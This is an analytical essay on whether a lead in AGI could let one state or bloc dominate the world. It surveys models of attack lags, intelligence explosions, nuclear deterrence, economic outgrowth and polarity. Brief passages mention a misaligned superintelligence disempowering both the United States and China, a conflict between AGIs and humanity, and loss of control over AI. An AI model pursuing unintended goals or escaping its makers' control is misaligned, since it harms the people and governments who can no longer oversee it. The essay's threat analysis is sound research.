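Having more rivals also discourages the leader from attacking, because it has to divide its resources among them and defeat them all. If it had an independent 90% chance of beating each of five rivals, its chance of beating all five would be 59%. But the outcomes might not be independent, since one attack could defeat all five if they ran the same model. If their systems differed, the leader would need a separate plan for each.

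Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that bargaining would save the follower, because any concessions would strengthen a leader that could still attack afterwards. They leave repeated encounters to later work. In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China in a single round and finds that each does best by sabotaging the other, although both would grow fastest if they cooperated. Competition gets worse in his models when he adds repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" or the option of striking first. He finds conditions for cooperation only when he includes dangers that threaten both sides, such as losing control of AI.

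### Lags and cyber attacks today

*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, puts the American lead over China in frontier models at two to three months, less than half the Institute for Progress's estimate. If L were four months, the lag of open-weight models, the follower would survive only if attacking took at least 120 days longer than defending.

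These figures are only a rough guide to L because they compare models that outsiders can test, and a developer might have a much better one that it has not released. The lag could also grow if China doesn't try to build AGI. In *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want a powerful general-purpose technology rather than AGI. CNAS finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not yet the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley.

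Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on cyber security research for attack and defence times, including Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that heavier spending eventually favours the defender. For example, an attacker and a defender might each find some of a system's 100 flaws at random, with the defender fixing those it finds. If each finds one, the defender has probably missed the attacker's flaw. If each finds 50, the attacker can still use about 25. At 90 each it can use about nine, and at 100 it can use none. The defender therefore gains the advantage only when it finds nearly all the flaws.

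AI might make that possible by searching for flaws far more thoroughly than people can. But the owners of the affected machines still have to install each fix, and many take weeks or months. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that developers give defenders a head start by using AI to find and patch flaws automatically before any AGI can attack.

None of this gives a value for A in a conflict between states. Breaking into a computer can take only hours, but permanently disabling a country means dealing with its army, its isolated networks and its ability to rebuild. No cyber attack has done that to a great power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a conflict between AGIs and humanity to look more like a conventional war, which they think their model fits poorly. The same caution applies to a war between two states that use AI.

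### The case that a short lead is enough

The argument that a short lead could be decisive requires an intelligence explosion that is fast, sustained and concentrated in one place. How much the leader can do with a given lead depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the follower is four months behind. If AI capability, by some measure, doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 26% more capable. If capability doubles every month, the leader's AI is 16 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, more than 100,000 times.

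Progress also has to continue long enough. If it hits a ceiling after three months, the follower will reach the same ceiling four months after the leader did. And it has to be limited to one developer, since a rival going through its own explosion at the same pace will soon have whatever the leader has now.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the example of a project that needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence and is six months ahead of its nearest rival. After nine months, the project's AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three months later it is strongly superintelligent. The rival is then still three months away from having an AI that does most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom thought that this would give the leading project a decisive strategic advantage.

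Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree with Bostrom about why the shape of takeoff matters. In their simple model the shape makes no difference, because a completed defence stops every attack, however capable the attacker is. They accept that it would matter if an attack's chance of success depended on relative capability. That assumption favours Bostrom and seems more realistic, because a defence designed by a human-level AI might not withstand an AI thousands of times more capable.

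Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says there is a serious chance that AI far smarter than people will arrive within the coming decade. *Foom & Doom 1* argues for a particularly sudden and localised version, in which someone discovers a fairly simple core of intelligence and builds an AI that is far more powerful than today's language models and uses much less compute. If this is right, today's lags and shares of compute are a poor guide to who will lead. The human brain shows that such an efficient design is possible, but not that one group will find it long before anyone else.

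A leader could also extend its lead by using it to hold others back. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a leader that interferes with its adversaries' AI development and turns its lead into an economic, then an industrial and eventually a military advantage, perhaps with new "wonder weapons". In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, L is fixed before the contest starts, but a leader that could sabotage its rivals' data centres would be able to lengthen it, and could win even if its final attack took years to prepare.

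### Turning AI into military power

The strongest objection, which CNAS made in August 2026, is that the first state to build AGI would not automatically dominate the world. The state would have to apply the AGI to specific valuable tasks, and the AGI would have to do them better or more cheaply than the alternatives. For some tasks that might prove unworkable. An AGI might design an excellent missile interceptor, for example, but the state would still need factories, materials, tests and trained crews to field thousands of them.

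The conversion argument is a reason to expect a long attack time. If the leader needs two years to build the weapons, a four-month lag won't decide the contest unless the leader can also keep its rivals from building their own. AI might shorten those two years by running the factories, but it would first need enough robots and machine tools.

*Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, Andrew Lohn's September 2026 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the problem into stages. Better AI must first provide a particular advantage, such as faster targeting, and that advantage must then produce victory despite the opponent's efforts to prevent it. Lohn expects AI to be decisive in some uses, but he thinks bottlenecks outside AI and the opponent's countermeasures will limit how many, and that the lead may be too small and brief to be decisive.

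In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) puts similar questions to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances would stop mattering. The objection might fail if AI became powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, but he doubts that the United States would still control such AI.

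The objection is convincing for AI that is somewhat better than people at most tasks. It is weaker for a superintelligence that could find a quicker route to victory than anyone has thought of. Nobody can rule out such a route, but assuming there is one means guessing about weapons that don't exist.

### Theft and leaks

A follower does not have to repeat all the leader's work. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* considers two uncertainties: whether AI progress leads to superintelligence or runs into limits, and whether catching up is easy. If progress leads to superintelligence, a narrow lead could be decisive, but rivals might quickly copy a breakthrough through espionage or leaked weights (a model's trained parameters). CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first.

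Stealing the weights could cut the lag to the time needed to copy the files and start running them. Running them takes chips, though, and China has a much smaller share of the world's compute than the United States, so it could run the same AI but far fewer copies of it. China would also have to steal the model before the leader attacked, which requires knowing that the model exists.

Disarming the rest in time may be hard. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, points out that the Soviet Sputnik launch in 1957 and the cheap, capable models from China's DeepSeek both came as a shock. An AI breakthrough is harder to detect than a secret nuclear test. A follower could miss the moment to act, but a leader might also fail to realise how far ahead it was, which would make it more reluctant to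 attack.

### Nuclear arsenals

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that nuclear weapons helped prevent total war between the United States and the Soviet Union because each side could expect to be destroyed in a second strike if it attacked first. The paper asks whether AGI will end that protection. AGI would do so only if the country leading in AI could find and disable almost every weapon its rival might use to retaliate, including those on submarines, or stop the missiles after launch.

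Even a very good attack leaves a large risk of failure. If the rival has 100 launchers and the leader has a 99% chance of disabling each one independently, the chance of disabling them all is only about 37%. With the payoffs used earlier, in which a failed attack is worth −100, the leader would need a chance above 60% to attack, so it would hold back. Missile defences could improve its odds by shooting down missiles from any launchers that survived. The 37% is only an illustration because it assumes independence, whereas a cyber attack on the command system might disable all the launchers at once or fail against all of them.

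A leader trying to rule the world would have to solve this problem for every nuclear state, or frighten the remaining ones into giving up. Some of the work, such as building sensors to track submarines across the oceans, needs a lot of equipment at sea as well as intelligence. The need for that equipment is the best reason to think that attack time would be measured in years, and so that a short lead would not be enough.

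### A leader's reasons not to strike

The first holder of superhuman AI might show the same restraint the United States showed during its early nuclear monopoly. By attacking, it could lose valuable trade, and other powers might join forces against it or impose sanctions if the attack failed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest designing AGIs to give much less weight to the distant future, so that permanent victory would be worth little more to them than a few years of sharing power. That would help only if developers could control their AGIs' goals.

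A government that cannot reliably control its superintelligence has reason to hesitate before attacking. An attack in the first weeks after building it would give enormous military authority to a system that its makers had barely tested. IAPS warns that a misaligned American superintelligence, one with goals its makers did not intend, could disempower both the United States and China.

The leader's strongest reason to strike is fear that its lead will not last. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that states race all-out because they believe the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.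 In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, such preparation shortens defence time and, if visible, also lowers the leader's estimate of its chance of winning. A state can start preparing before anyone has AGI.

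## Could one country outgrow all the others without a fight?

A leader that could not disarm its rivals might still outgrow them so much that they stopped counting as poles. For this to happen, AI would have to make growth accelerate for years, and the leader would have to keep others from copying its technology. The leader and its allies would probably also need more than half of the world economy, and the United States alone has about a quarter. A coalition is therefore more likely to outgrow the rest than a single country, but even a coalition would struggle to keep its technology to itself.

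### Why accelerating growth widens a lead

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, sets out the argument, starting from how economies have grown until now. Their output has grown exponentially, by a constant percentage each year, doubling roughly every 30 years. If American output is eight times British output and both double every 30 years, American output will still be eight times as large in a century.

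Growth rarely accelerates for long because a country can use its output to build more machines but can't quickly use it to add workers. AGI and capable robots would remove that limit. A country could keep turning output into more labour, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise.

In the simplest version, each economy's growth rate is proportional to its own size, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate:

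dY/dt = Y², which gives Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − Y₀t)

Here Y is output, Y₀ is output at the start and t is time. If the leader starts at 1.0 and the follower at 0.9, they develop like this:

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 12 | 92% |

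The formula gives the leader infinite output at t = 1, so it must stop holding before then, when the economy runs into physical limits. Until that point the follower grows along the same path as the leader, always 0.11 units of time behind. The gap in output still widens, because both economies grow more in each successive 0.11 units.

In Davidson's example, a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is 14 years ahead if both grow at 3% a year. If growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, the same 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large. A modest initial lead can be enough, but only if growth becomes extremely fast.

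Most economists doubt that it will, as Davidson acknowledges. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. If growth rose from 3% to 3.5% and stayed there, the country 14 years ahead would be about 1.6 times the other's size instead of 1.5 times.

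### Trade and foreign suppliers

The two-country example leaves out trade. When countries trade freely, each one's machines and ideas help the others grow, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters more than the size of any member. If the United States cut itself off, the other 75% of the world economy could keep trading and would outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. A country with less than that has little bargaining power in trade talks, since refusing to trade would shrink its share.

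Davidson thinks a country that leads in AI could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If AI also raised the ratio of American output to everyone else's eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce about 73% of the total. The same increase would give China two thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries, more than half of them before the Industrial Revolution, and left it far below 50%.

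A bloc could pass half of world output sooner than a single country could. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce about 50.5%, though losing any one member would put the bloc below half.

Even a country with most of the world's output depends on foreign suppliers. The United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make advanced chips on its own. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with 60% of the world economy would still have 60%, and if its output was doubling every year, it would soon recover. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely, since that would only slow the leader's growth for a while.

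But the damage might not be equal. If the leader's output fell to a fifth while everyone else's fell to a third, its share would drop from 60% to 47%, and the rest of the world could outgrow it. A leader that relied on a few foreign companies that were hard to replace would have to find substitutes before it risked a break.

### Copying

Followers can copy technologies that the leader had to invent, which Davidson considers the most serious obstacle to outgrowing the world. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. More recently, DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training methods and improving on them. OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing time. Followers can also distill any model they can rent, by training their own model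 on its outputs, and take apart any robot they can buy.

Companies in the leading country would spread its technology because each one profits from selling abroad. An American firm that sells AI services to a German manufacturer receives the whole payment, while the whole country shares the resulting loss in America's share of the world economy. AI would also be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson therefore expects American AI to direct German workers in German factories. The robots they built would stay in Germany and build the next generation there. If several American AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the gains.

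Critics answer that people can copy new technology only at human speed. If AI made the leading country's industry move a hundred times as fast as it does now, German engineers would still need months to take a new robot apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would also become rarer once AI systems did the secret work, because a foreign government could no longer bribe an employee who knew the secrets.

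Davidson replies that followers would have AI too, so copying should speed up about as much as inventing. He concedes that a country six months behind in the middle of an intelligence explosion might have much weaker AI and copy too slowly. Who is right then depends on when the new factories are built. If AI progress hits a limit while most of them are still unbuilt, followers will soon have AI nearly as good as the leader's and years in which to use it. If they are built in the same few months as the explosion, followers will be too late. A monopoly supplier such as ASML might gain from the delay, because it could refuse a poor offer from the leader and wait six months for the runner-up.

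AGI might also increase economies of scale, which would help whoever was already large. Companies stop growing partly because large numbers of people are hard to manage and want different things. Copies of one AI working for one owner would cause fewer of these problems, so a single organisation could run much more of an economy. A country that builds more robots also learns more about building them. But the rest of the world would have that advantage if it built more robots in total than the leader, so the dividing line is again half the world economy.

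### What a fixed lag costs poorer countries

A delay in adopting AI has the same effect on countries that are not competing for the lead. In an August 2026 estimate for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, the delay comes from wages and prices. A robot that costs $50,000 a year pays for itself in Seattle if it replaces a worker who earns $65,000, but in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker earns $2,000, replacing them would lose $48,000 a year. Poorer countries also pay more for loans and often lack reliable electricity.

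Latham-Proença's *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026) describes an economy as a long list of tasks, each of which passes to a machine once the machine is cheaper than a person. If machines cost ten times more relative to workers in a poor country than in a rich one, and machine costs halve every three years, the poor country automates each task about ten years later.

In the central scenario, automation takes 15 years in the leading economies, which end up growing at 18% a year. Poorer countries follow ten years behind. After 25 years, average incomes in the developing world are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. A rough check gives a similar figure, since ten years of growth multiplies income by 1.3 at 3% a year and by 5.2 at 18%. Coefficient Giving values each year taken off the delay at $42.6 trillion, more than a third of the world's annual output.

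The 18% growth rate assumes that machines take over nearly all work, including physical work. If growth reached only 5%, ten years of it would multiply output by about 1.6. On the other hand, the model assumes that every country eventually completes the transition, and some may not. Britain's income per head was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's now, so two centuries of industrial technology have not closed the gap.

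The rivals most likely to become poles trail the leader by months. At 18% annual growth, a country six months behind would produce 8% less than the leader. If output doubled every month, the same country would produce one sixty-fourth as much. A six-month lag would therefore matter little even in a boom faster than any in history, and would be decisive only if factories and robots could multiply in weeks or months.

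### RAND's model of lasting and fading leads

Britain once had a near-monopoly on industrial machinery, and the United States once dominated semiconductors. Both leads eroded, even though Britain tried to keep its technology at home. In the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when a lead in AGI would not erode.

His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in the hardware they have to run it. The leader begins with an advantage that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. If the gaps did not affect one another, they would normally close as the follower copied and invested. Three mechanisms can make them widen instead:

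- **Intelligence explosion:** a gap in quality feeds itself.
- **Deployment flywheel:** wider use produces data that improves the AI, and better AI finds wider use.
- **Hardware moat:** income from AI pays for more hardware, which allows wider use, which improves the AI and brings in more income.

When hardware is plentiful, the flywheel comes down to two equations. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale:

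dx/dt = βz − ax

dz/dt = ρx − cz

Here a and c are the rates at which each gap closes by itself, β is how strongly use improves quality, and ρ is how strongly quality increases use. The lead grows if β × ρ is greater than a × c and shrinks if it is smaller. Suppose each gap would close by 20% a year by itself, so a × c is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead shrinks by about 10% a year. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows by about 10% a year, even though the follower copies just as fast.

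When hardware is scarce, the leader's advantage depends on how much of its income it reinvests. If the quality and hardware gaps would otherwise each close by 20% a year and capital moves quickly, a leader that spent about 10% of its output on AI hardware would keep pulling ahead as long as β was above 0.2. A leader that spent 1%, roughly the share of world output that now goes into AI chips and data centres, would lose its lead at every value of β that Sytsma considers. In his model, slow capital markets can delay the widening of the lead but cannot reverse it when the technology gap is growing by itself.

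Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. In others, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which would require it to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. That happened in 39% of the runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, and in 62% of those with a two-year head start and fast investment.

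These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The rate at which a quality gap feeds itself varied from −0.30 to +0.50, and any value above zero counts as an intelligence explosion. About five eighths of the runs, or 2,500, would therefore have had one, and 1,942 of those (about 78%) reached the hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the remaining 1,500 or so (about 5%) did. The 5% is the better guide for a reader who thinks an intelligence explosion unlikely. Sytsma does not present any of the results as forecasts.

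Almost all of those 82 cases came from the hardware moat. Only two came from the flywheel alone, because rapid deployment soon ran into a shortage of hardware. The 82 cases also took longer. In Sytsma's own summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

The study also tests two ways a follower could respond once the leader's income was five times its own. The more forceful one slows the leader's research and restricts its access to hardware. At full strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but only 12% of those with one. The milder one, keeping the leader's AI out of other markets, prevented such a gap in 19% and 1% of these cases, respectively. Acting earlier generally helped more than acting more forcefully. A follower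 with a fifth of the leader's income could restrict the leader's hardware only if it controlled something the leader needed, such as the supply of advanced chips.

The model omits third countries, alliances and trade between the blocs. It assumes that the leader keeps control of its AGI and that copying gets no easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if copying did get easier, the gap could stop growing at some very large size.

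### Keeping the technology at home

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Its companies would lose revenue, perhaps to Chinese competitors, and the whole country would be poorer for a time. Many Americans would also object to shutting out other democracies.

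He sees two ways this could happen anyway. A small group might seize power in the leading country, use obedient AI to run the government and the economy, and block any trade it chose. More plausibly, the United States and its allies might extend their controls on chip exports until authoritarian countries fell far behind, or a Chinese-led bloc might do the same to the United States and its allies.

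Members of such a bloc would have reason to worry about one another, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has less to fear because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. An alliance of democracies has no such government over it, and its members have quarrelled over trade even when none of them had a prospect of permanent dominance.

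A company would be easier to coordinate than a country but would start much smaller. In Davidson's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI buys $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before rivals catch up. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive capital, so the company would have to double its capital every month to overtake it. Davidson estimated that capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, and at that rate the company would need nearly nine years. He later raised the company's chances, because its AI could improve a great deal before the race to build began, but he still thinks it is unlikely to succeed. The government would also have strong reasons to intervene.

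### Space

A lead built on better technology ends when technology reaches its limits and the followers catch up. Forethought suggests a leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have an economic base far larger than any on Earth.

If countries claimed shares of space in proportion to their economies, a country with 90% of world output would end up with 90% of the solar system's resources, and followers could no longer catch up just by learning the same technology. If the first to arrive could take nearly everything, a country with 60% of output might end up with more than 99%. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could do this. Other countries might foresee the danger and resist, unless the leader could convince them that it would respect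 their sovereignty.

### Whether rivals would allow it

A larger economy does not automatically give a country control over others. The American economy is about 15 times Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either, because both have nuclear weapons. A country that had outgrown all the others would still face those arsenals, and using its technology to overcome them would involve a fight, or at least the threat of one.

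Rivals could also act long before that. Davidson sets aside military intervention, but a government that expected to become permanently irrelevant would have a strong motive to block the leader's trade or sabotage its data centres. The United States might do so if it were falling behind. CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

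## Are several great powers more or less stable than one or two?

Political scientists have not settled this, partly because some use "stable" to mean peaceful and others use it to mean long-lasting. Since 1816, wars involving great powers have been rarest when there were two such powers, but that finding rests on the Cold War alone. Systems with several powers have lasted longest. Some writers expect a single power to end up in permanent control, but whether that happens depends on how fast the yearly chance of a takeover shrinks.

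### What scholars have meant by "stable"

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, included both peace and durability in their definition of stability. They called a system of states stable if it would probably keep its essential features and most of its members, avoid domination by one nation, and avoid large-scale war.

Waltz changed his definition of "stability". In 1964 he counted both how long a system lasted and how peacefully it adjusted to change. By 1979 he counted only how long it lasted, and he later called the earlier definition a mistake. His claim that a two-power world is stable therefore means different things depending on when he made it. *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth 1999) requires both durability and peacefulness. Monteiro avoids the word because it has had so many definitions.

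### Several powers

Deutsch and Singer's main argument is that having more powers favours peace because each government has limited attention. With n powers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of relationships grows much faster than the number of powers. If a government divides its attention equally, each rival gets a share of 1/(n − 1). Deutsch and Singer assumed that a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before the two drift towards armed conflict. If the minimum were 20%, any two of five powers could fight, because each would get 25% of the other's attention. With eight powers the share would fall to about 14%, too little for any pair to fight.

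A world with more great powers has more pairs that could fight, so it can have more wars in total even if each pair fights less often. The last two columns of this table show the total risk under two simple assumptions, with the two-power world set at 1.

| Powers | Pairs | Attention per rival | Total risk if each pair's risk is proportional to attention | Total risk if it is proportional to attention squared |
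|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 28 | 14% | 4 | 0.57 |

If halving the attention two states pay each other only halves their risk of war, eight powers would fight four times as many wars as two. Deutsch and Singer's argument that multipolar systems are more stable requires the risk to fall faster than attention, as it would if war were unlikely below some minimum level of attention. Nobody has measured how fast it falls. States also divide their attention unequally. Before 1914, France watched Germany far more closely than it watched Japan.

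Alliances are another difficulty for a world of several powers. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder, in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), described two opposite ways they can fail. In 1914 the powers behaved like prisoners chained together, because each felt it could not do without its ally and so followed it into war. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that another country would take on the burden of stopping Hitler. Christensen and Snyder attributed the difference to leaders' beliefs about war. Leaders who think attackers have the advantage expect an abandoned ally to fall quickly, so they stand by it unconditionally, while those who think defenders have the advantage feel safe enough to let others fight first.

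A bystander may even profit from the fighting. *The Foundations of Political Realism* mathematically models three equal agents that can help or harm one another, and the arrangement each agent values most is one in which the other two attack each other. The model's settings were picked because they seemed to produce the desired behaviour, so it is only an illustration.

### Two powers

Waltz thought two powers would keep the peace better than several because each has only one serious rival to watch. When one gains an advantage, the other notices and responds quickly, so small gains don't pile up. Among several powers, each can see the same gain as a problem for another power to deal with. He also thought that with several great powers, small allies could more easily drag them into unwanted wars, since each great power then depends more on its allies.

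Mearsheimer agreed that a two-power world is the most peaceful, and added that it involves the least fear. Neither power has to worry about a coalition of other great powers, and neither can leave a third to resist its rival. Each has to rely mainly on its own arms and factories, which Mearsheimer considered a quicker and more dependable way to restore the balance of power than negotiating an alliance.

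Dale Copeland, another political scientist, drew a different conclusion from the fact that each power is the other's only real threat. He argued that major wars tend to start when a strong state expects to decline. Suppose two powers are equal today, but one will be 50% stronger in ten years. The other may prefer to fight now, while it has an even chance. If there were several powers, it would also have to consider that bystanders could emerge from the war stronger than either side, but with only two, it has one enemy to beat. The watchfulness Waltz described could then make matters worse, because a state that watches its rival closely will see its own decline coming.

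The Cold War ended without direct war between the superpowers, which seems to support Waltz. Monteiro objects that calling the period peaceful overlooks wars between a superpower and a weaker state, and proxy wars among weaker states. The wars in Korea and Vietnam were among the deadliest of the century.

### One power

Wohlforth argued in 1999 that a world with one great power was both peaceful and durable. He thought it lacked two causes of past wars, rivalry for leadership and manoeuvring among the major states to keep one another in check. No state would want to attract the full hostility of the United States. Lesser powers would find it easier to side with the United States than to oppose it, and once it took sides in a quarrel, everyone would know who would win. He thought the main danger was that the United States would withdraw from world affairs.

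Monteiro thinks a single great power makes wars involving smaller states more likely. During the Cold War, a small state threatened by one superpower could often turn to the other, which made the threat riskier to carry out. With only one great power, a small state has no such sponsor. Some small states, unsure of the great power's intentions, will arm themselves, and the great power may attack to stop them.

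The kind of war then depends on what the sole great power wants. If it defends the existing order or tries to improve its position, Monteiro expects it to fight small states that resist. If it withdraws, he expects wars between other major powers, such as nuclear-armed neighbours. He thinks a new sole power will usually start by dominating, because it inherits alliances from the previous era, and may later withdraw as its wars become more of a burden. In the 1990s the United States did both at once, policing Europe and East Asia but largely staying out of Africa after leaving Somalia.

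Wohlforth (2012) conceded that his earlier theory was incomplete. It depended on the great power's choice to stay involved, and it covered wars among major powers but explained little about wars against small ones. But he doubted that a sponsor makes small states safer overall, because alliances can also spread or prolong a war. Many scholars think superpower involvement made regional wars much deadlier.

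### What the record of wars can show

Monteiro tested the claim that a world with one great power is peaceful against a list of wars between states since 1816. He counted in "great-power years", so a year with six great powers counts as six. The last row uses the same data but shows the length of each period divided by the number of wars.

| | Several powers, 1816–1945 | Two powers, 1946–1989 | One power, 1990–2011 |
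|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Share of those years at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Chance of a new war per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |
| Calendar years per war | 4 | 15 | 5.5 |

The one-power period is by far the worst by Monteiro's measures, but the period with several powers is worst if we count the calendar years in which any great power was at war. That period had about six great powers at a time, and each had its own wars. The better measure depends on what a person wants to know. Someone who governs a great power might care about the share of years it will spend at war, while someone who lives in a small country has more reason to care how often any great power goes to war and how many people die.

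Wohlforth made a similar objection. He pointed out that Monteiro's measures amount to counting the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. He thought the period after 1990 was the most peaceful since the seventeenth century by almost any other measure, including the number of wars, the number of people killed and a person's chance of dying in organised violence. Monteiro's count also gives the Second World War the same weight as the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo.

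These numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion anyway. If wars arrive at random at a steady rate, four wars in 22 years would fit a true average of anything from one every two years to one every 20, and three wars in 44 years would fit anything from one every five years to one every 71. These ranges overlap, so chance could account for the difference between the two-power and one-power periods.

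There is also only one example of each kind of system. Nuclear weapons appeared just as the world went from several great powers to two, so we can't separate their effect on the Cold War from the effect of having two great powers. For earlier periods, *The Foundations of Political Realism* argues that theories about the balance of power rest mainly on modern European history, and that some of their predictions don't fit the evidence.

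A statistical study by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found only a weak link between the number of great powers and war. He argues that having several powers makes it harder to predict who will join a war, but that leaders respond to this uncertainty differently. A cautious leader holds back, as Deutsch and Singer would hope, while a gambler may attack on the chance that nobody will intervene, as Waltz would fear. If so, leaders' attitude to risk matters more than the number of powers. Wohlforth reports that many political scientists now doubt that polarity explains very much.

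### How long each kind of system lasts

In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz argued that a world with one great power is less durable than one with two or more. He expected the dominant state to take on too many tasks abroad and exhaust itself. Even if it showed restraint, he expected weaker states to worry about its future conduct, build up their own strength and form alliances against it. His examples were the reactions to Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler.

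Those examples are less apt than they look, because each of these rulers was trying to dominate a system that still had other great powers, and Britain's navy was always stronger than Napoleon's. They show that states resist a power that is trying to become dominant, but not how states respond once it is too strong to oppose. Wohlforth had the latter situation in mind when he wrote that no state would be able to take on the United States for many decades.

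Waltz replied that a balance would return but admitted that his theory could not predict when, which makes the theory hard to refute. It is also unclear whether American primacy has ended. Brooks and Wohlforth have since called unipolarity an inadequate concept for measuring how the American position has changed, and they put China in a class by itself. They still expect that the United States will long remain the only state capable of being a superpower. In 2026, Randall Schweller described the present system as an unbalanced form of bipolarity.

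In Deutsch and Singer's model, a balance among several powers eventually destroys itself, but they judged a tight two-power system much less stable in both the short and long run. They favoured a move to several powers because it might give people time to find a better basis for world order, provided the spread of nuclear weapons could be slowed.

### Does history end with one power?

Some writers on AI think the details matter little in the long run. A world with several powers can become a world with one through war, a technical breakthrough or a treaty. If that change is irreversible, they argue, it will eventually happen. They see the alternative as a permanent arms race in which no side ever gains a decisive lead, or no side ever uses one.

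If the chance of a takeover stayed at 1% a year, the chance that several powers remain after t years would be 0.99 to the power t. It would fall to one half after about 69 years and to less than 1% after 500. A lower constant chance only delays this result. At 0.1% a year, the chance would fall to one half after about 690 years.

But the chance need not stay constant. Suppose it starts at 1% and shrinks by 3% of its value every year, so that it is 0.97% in the second year and about 0.74% after a decade. The yearly chances then add up to a finite total:

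0.01 + 0.01 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.97² + … = 0.01 / 0.03 ≈ 0.33

Suppose the chance of a takeover is 1% in the first year and shrinks by 3% of its value each year. The yearly chances then add up to about 0.33, and the chance of never having a takeover is about e to the power −0.33, or 72%, so about 28% of such worlds ever have one. If the yearly chance shrinks by only 1% of its value, the total is 1 and about 63% have a takeover. If the chance shrinks too slowly, every world eventually has one. For example, if it is one in 100 in the first year, one in 101 in the second, one in 102 in the third and so on, half the worlds have had a takeover after about a century and nine tenths after about nine centuries.

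History suggests that 1% a year is too high, at least for the weapons of past centuries. Europe's great powers went from 1648 to 1945 without any one of them permanently subduing the rest. At 1% a year, the chance of going almost 300 years without this happening would have been about 5%.

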